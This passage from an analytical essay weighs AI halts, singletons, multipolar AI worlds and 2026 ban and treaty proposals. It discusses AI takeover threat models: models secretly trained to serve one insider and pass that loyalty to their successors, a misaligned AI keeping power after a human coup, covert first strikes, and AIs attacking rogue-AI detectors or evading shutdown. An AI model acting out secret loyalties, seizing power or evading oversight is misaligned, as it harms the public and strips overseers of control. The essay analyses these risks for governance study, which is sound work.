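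Policing would have to be almost perfect because of those few people. If they are one in a million of the population, there are about 8,000 of them, and reducing their number wouldn't help much. Suppose each could kill between a million and ten billion people, with every tenfold step in that range equally likely. Halving their number would prevent a disaster only if the weapon was too weak for half of them to cause one but strong enough for all of them to do so. The chance of that is log₁₀ 2 / 4, or about 7.5%.

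Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what near-total policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch the police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI monitor the officers for abuse.

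Bostrom calculates that if this system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, it would have cost about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1% of world output after adjusting for price differences between countries and slightly over 1% at market exchange rates. He adds that the system might pay for itself by reducing crime.

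Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would also need strong global governance, because domestic surveillance wouldn't be enough if a technology gave an advantage to the state that struck first, or if one country refused to watch its own citizens. He mentions AI among the technologies that might give such an advantage. He accepts that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single superpower able to impose controls on everyone in an emergency would be enough.

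This is a serious but limited argument for having the power to impose a halt. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also declines to say whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh their dangers. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay criticising his remedy, at first treated that remedy as a complete plan. After a reader objected, the author agreed that Bostrom was offering one reason in favour, not a final verdict.

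The remedy also depends on what the dangerous technology requires. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs the machines. Controlling the supply of AI chips would be a similar measure, and far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera, but it would work only while advanced AI requires many specialised chips. A halt on AI also wouldn't protect anyone from a black ball in biology, which the leader's own AI might discover.

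### No outside society

According to Bostrom, the main danger of a singleton is that it might be a bad one. States can be bad too, but the whole of civilisation goes bad if a singleton does.

Other countries limit the damage that a bad government can do. They may overtake it or intervene, and its people can emigrate to them or copy their ideas. Many East Germans watched West German television and could compare it with what their own government told them. In 1989 tens of thousands left through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and within months the government had lost power. A bad world order would not be limited in this way, because there would be no countries outside it.

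A good singleton could reduce this danger by keeping many different societies within it, but a bad one would have little reason to, and people can't know in advance which kind they will get. Bostrom also worries that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. Even without arrests, constant surveillance could make people cautious and conventional.

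Stopping AI projects is a much narrower goal than governing the world, but it may require powers that are just as broad. An enforcer able to find and shut down any AI project on Earth could probably do the same to a newspaper or an opposition party, since both depend on computers. The halt would also deny its opponents comparable AI, which might be the only thing that could protect them.

Treaties can partly separate the power to inspect from the power to enforce. An inspectorate that can count chips but has no army is much less dangerous than an AI that can destroy chips anywhere. But if a powerful government refuses to cooperate, the inspectorate has to rely on other countries' armies to enforce the treaty.

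### How a small group could take over

The people in charge of a halt might use the same AI to seize power at home. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could do this in an established democracy. This would be possible mainly because AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part.

Forethought identifies three conditions that would make such a coup more likely. The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. For example, a head of state could replace much of the army with machines that follow even the leader's illegal orders. The second is secret loyalty. Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appeared to work normally, and the model might pass this loyalty on to the successors it helped to build. The third is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI that is far better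 than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A halt would deliberately create exclusive access and make it last. It would also make the other two conditions more dangerous. If several companies supplied a country's military AI, a secret loyalty in one model might affect only part of the army, and the other models might help expose it. But if one AI enforced the halt everywhere, a single secret loyalty could decide who ruled the world.

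Forethought recommends that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, have outsiders test them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments make sure no single person can direct the AI in their armed forces. An enforcer could adopt some of these measures. It could, for example, give courts, parliaments and foreign governments each access to the leading AI, even if nobody else could build one. But the people in control would have to share it voluntarily, and once the halt was in place nobody could make them keep sharing it.

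A human coup could also help a misaligned AI. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power, and couldn't easily use other people to check it. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. If so, the risks of human tyranny and of losing control of AI would increase together.

### One AI or many?

A halt has to be judged against the multipolar world it would replace. Suppose one world has a single controlling AI and the other has five equally strong AIs. In both, each AI has an independent chance of being bad, either because it is misaligned or because bad people control it.

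| Chance that each AI is bad | Chance of disaster with one AI | With five AIs, if one bad AI is enough | With five AIs, if most must be bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 60% | 60% | 99% | 68% |

If attack is so much easier than defence that one bad AI can ruin everything, a single AI is always safer than several. If the good AIs can contain a bad minority, five are much safer than one, unless each is more likely to be bad than good. Five are also no safer than one if they all share the same flaw, which might happen if developers copy each other's methods.

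Millidge also argues that having many AIs would let people learn from their mistakes. If only one AI will ever be in control, its builders have to align it correctly the first time. He says that someone trying to align GPT-4 in 2015, without having seen anything like it, would almost certainly have failed, but developers found methods that worked fairly well after several years of practice on earlier models. With many AIs, the first powerful one could turn out badly and a better one might soon replace it. Similarly, society contains many criminals without collapsing because most people cooperate to restrain them.

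However, AIs in a multipolar world would face competitive pressure against helping people, and even those that start out aligned could drift as they learn from each other. The safety of such a world therefore depends on its AIs staying mostly good, as well as starting that way.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a faster way for a multipolar world to fail. It argues that if many people have AIs that follow orders and can improve themselves, whoever attacks first will probably win, by hiding and improving their AI until nobody can match it. Vicious people might attack while better people hoped for peace. If ten groups had such AIs and each had a 1% chance of attacking in any year, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one attack within ten years. According to a later addition to the essay, the first groups to control such an AI would probably try to stop the others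 before an attack, even if doing so was risky.

The argument depends on the first attacker winning. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because an attacker would expect retaliation. AI would be more dangerous if attackers could hide from retaliation or destroy a victim's ability to respond, and less dangerous if other groups could find the attacker's data centre and work together to shut it down.

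### Safeguards that work both ways

Computer security that keeps out a misaligned AI also keeps an aligned one from stopping a dangerous rival. Millidge points out that many safety measures therefore make a multipolar world more likely, even if the people who introduce them don't want one. If a multipolar world is worse than one with a single AI in charge, these measures could do more harm than good.

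This is a weak reason to leave computers insecure. Doing so would make sense only for someone confident that the first AI able to exploit the weaknesses would be aligned and controlled by good people. Criminals could also exploit them long before then. But Millidge's point means that a world with strong defences needs another way to deal with dangerous projects, since an aligned AI may be unable to stop them.

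### Does any single act have to be decisive?

Christiano argued in 2022 that the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act was misguided. He thought aligned AIs could reduce the danger in many ordinary ways, none of which has to be decisive. They could do alignment research, produce convincing evidence that misaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if other AIs have already secured vulnerable computers and taken the most profitable work, a new misaligned AI will find fewer easy ways to gain power.

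Christiano thinks looking for one decisive act leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI companies should do. A reader who found this persuasive compared gradual progress to extending human life a little at a time, so that each gain lets people survive until the next. But the reader thought this approach depended on a slow takeoff. If an AI can go from human level to superintelligence in days, a few months' worth of better security and research may make no difference, and only a drastic intervention will be enough.

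The evidence on training times suggests that takeoff with current methods would be slow enough for Christiano's approach to have a chance. The small improvements it relies on reduce the risk from the next dangerous project, but they don't guarantee that nobody will ever build one.

### Spreading the change over many institutions

Critch's "pivotal process" divides the work among many institutions. For example, companies could design different parts of his "AI immune system," such as devices that shut down rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses, and each government could decide whether to install them on its territory. If one laboratory imposed the system on everyone, that would be a pivotal act. Critch argues that the process would be safer because the world wouldn't change all at once. It also wouldn't require a laboratory whose staff would break laws and violate borders. He doesn't predict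 that the institutions will manage to cooperate.

Yudkowsky objected that the example was vague, and other readers raised engineering problems. One said that engineers can make a simple system almost impossible to hack by giving it fixed code, several computers that check each other, and very few connections. Another replied that recognising a rogue AI is not simple, because the detector would have to process large amounts of information from unsafe machines and receive regular updates, which would give a clever AI ways to attack it.

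Mistakes would be dangerous too. If the network checked a million machines a day and raised a false alarm once in a million checks, it would destroy one harmless machine a day on average. A reader also asked what an American system would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia. Firing a pulse weapon into either country could start a war.

Under Critch's proposal, China would decide what to install in China. This avoids that problem but leaves a gap wherever a government refuses. A process spread over many institutions is therefore less likely than a single act to end in tyranny, but more likely to leave some dangerous projects running.

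### Showing the danger and switching off

The Existential Risk Observatory proposes that an aligned AI should demonstrate its power, warn people and switch itself off. Its essay *What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do* calls this a "gentle foom" ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence, and to "foom" is to improve extremely fast). The organisation prefers this to an AI that enforces any set of values, even carefully chosen ones, because many people would object to the values and nobody could change them afterwards.

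The plan would leave the final decision to people, but a demonstration can backfire. Bostrom recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard wanted the United States to demonstrate the atomic bomb over an unpopulated area instead of destroying a city. The United States bombed two cities, and Stalin responded by speeding up the Soviet programme. In July 1946, while the United Nations was discussing the Baruch Plan, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in front of Soviet and other foreign observers. The tests didn't persuade the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan.

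An AI demonstration would differ in one respect, because the AI would also endanger its own builders. Governments that saw a superintelligence might conclude that nobody could control one. But a government that trusted its own engineers could just as well conclude that it should build the next one first. Unless the AI deleted its weights, whoever had a copy might turn it back on. If it deleted every copy, it could not help if people chose badly.

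### Bans and agreements in late 2026

Governments and legislators are discussing limits that would apply to everyone. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The agency would monitor advanced AI and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence from being built anywhere.

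The summary defines superintelligence broadly, to include AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, AI that could easily be modified to do so, and AI capable of disempowering humanity. This is a much lower threshold than far exceeding the best humans at almost everything, and it could cover systems that already exist or soon will. A low threshold leaves more room for error, but it also gives more companies and users a reason to oppose the ban.

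In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported that employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill. It was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Democrats have since won both houses. In *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Gioino (2026) notes that Sanders will have a Democratic Senate majority when he tries again in January. That majority may not support a ban, and Trump could veto one.

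The public may be more receptive. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Sanders told the Senate in December that experts' fears might be misplaced but that he would "rather be safe than sorry". In September, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

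The British government has proposed something milder. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. As the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains, countries would agree on four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
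- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham's warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him saying this "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and has no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The first aim is therefore hard to meet, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for a superintelligence.

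The proposal wouldn't ban superintelligence or limit training, and G20 declarations aren't legally binding. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. An agreement without them would leave out the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

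### From pivotal acts to treaties

Some of the people best known for discussing pivotal acts now want governments to stop AI development instead. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He and Soares also argued for an international ban in their 2025 book, and his institute, MIRI, has drafted a treaty with detailed limits on chips and training.

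MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, has made a related case to Canada's parliament. According to openparliament.ca, he said the world needs to be able to make, verify and enforce agreements to stop advancing the most powerful AI. He compared this to building an off-switch that countries could use if they found the political will, which he said they don't yet have.

The move away from pivotal acts has a lot to do with pessimism about alignment, since such an act needs an AI that its builders can trust with enormous power. In an online discussion, one person who had often considered pivotal acts said that alignment no longer seemed tractable enough for humanity to rely on an aligned AI. They wanted to slow or stop AI development and work on human enhancement instead, until a later generation was better placed to solve alignment. Another participant, who also no longer saw pivotal acts as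 the best way forward, favoured international agreements to ban dangerous technology. When someone suggested that less consensual measures might be appropriate if such efforts failed, this participant answered that it would probably be too late by the time anyone was sure.

These advocates still want a halt, and some would enforce it with military force. But under a treaty the leading countries would have to stop too, and people could inspect the rules and change them. That would remove the most dangerous feature of the end-of-history scenario, an enforcer that keeps the forbidden technology for itself.

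### Could an agreement come in time?

Treaties may be too slow. Bostrom points out that governments need time to understand why they should cooperate, to negotiate terms and to set up institutions. One reluctant country can delay an agreement for years, and by the time that country is ready, another may have changed its mind. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and disarmament could have saved them more than ten trillion dollars. Yet after decades of effort, they still had thousands of warheads.

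The warning could also come too late. Bostrom describes a scientific paper that seems harmless until a blogger explains how to use it for mass destruction, leaving governments hours or days to respond. A published AI model could cause a similar problem if someone discovered a cheap way to make it much more capable. Even if every government then agreed on a ban, copies would already be on people's computers.

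A treaty can be too weak as well as too slow. If countries accept only limits their companies would have followed anyway, it changes very little. If the limits are strict, governments have more reason to cheat, and the other signatories must be prepared to confront a nuclear power that does. People who expect a fast takeoff may therefore think a careful group with an aligned AI should act alone if it gets the chance, though a group in that much of a hurry would have little time to check whether its AI was aligned.

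Bostrom proposes to solve the problem of timing by building the means of control in advance and leaving them mostly unused, much like Bourgon's off-switch. Governments could register large groups of chips, train inspectors and agree on emergency procedures before deciding whether to stop anything. He admits that a surveillance system on standby would already make oppression more likely, because a future government could turn it on for its own purposes. The size of that risk depends on what the system watches. A register of data centres would be of limited use to a dictator, who would gain far more from a network of cameras worn around people's necks.
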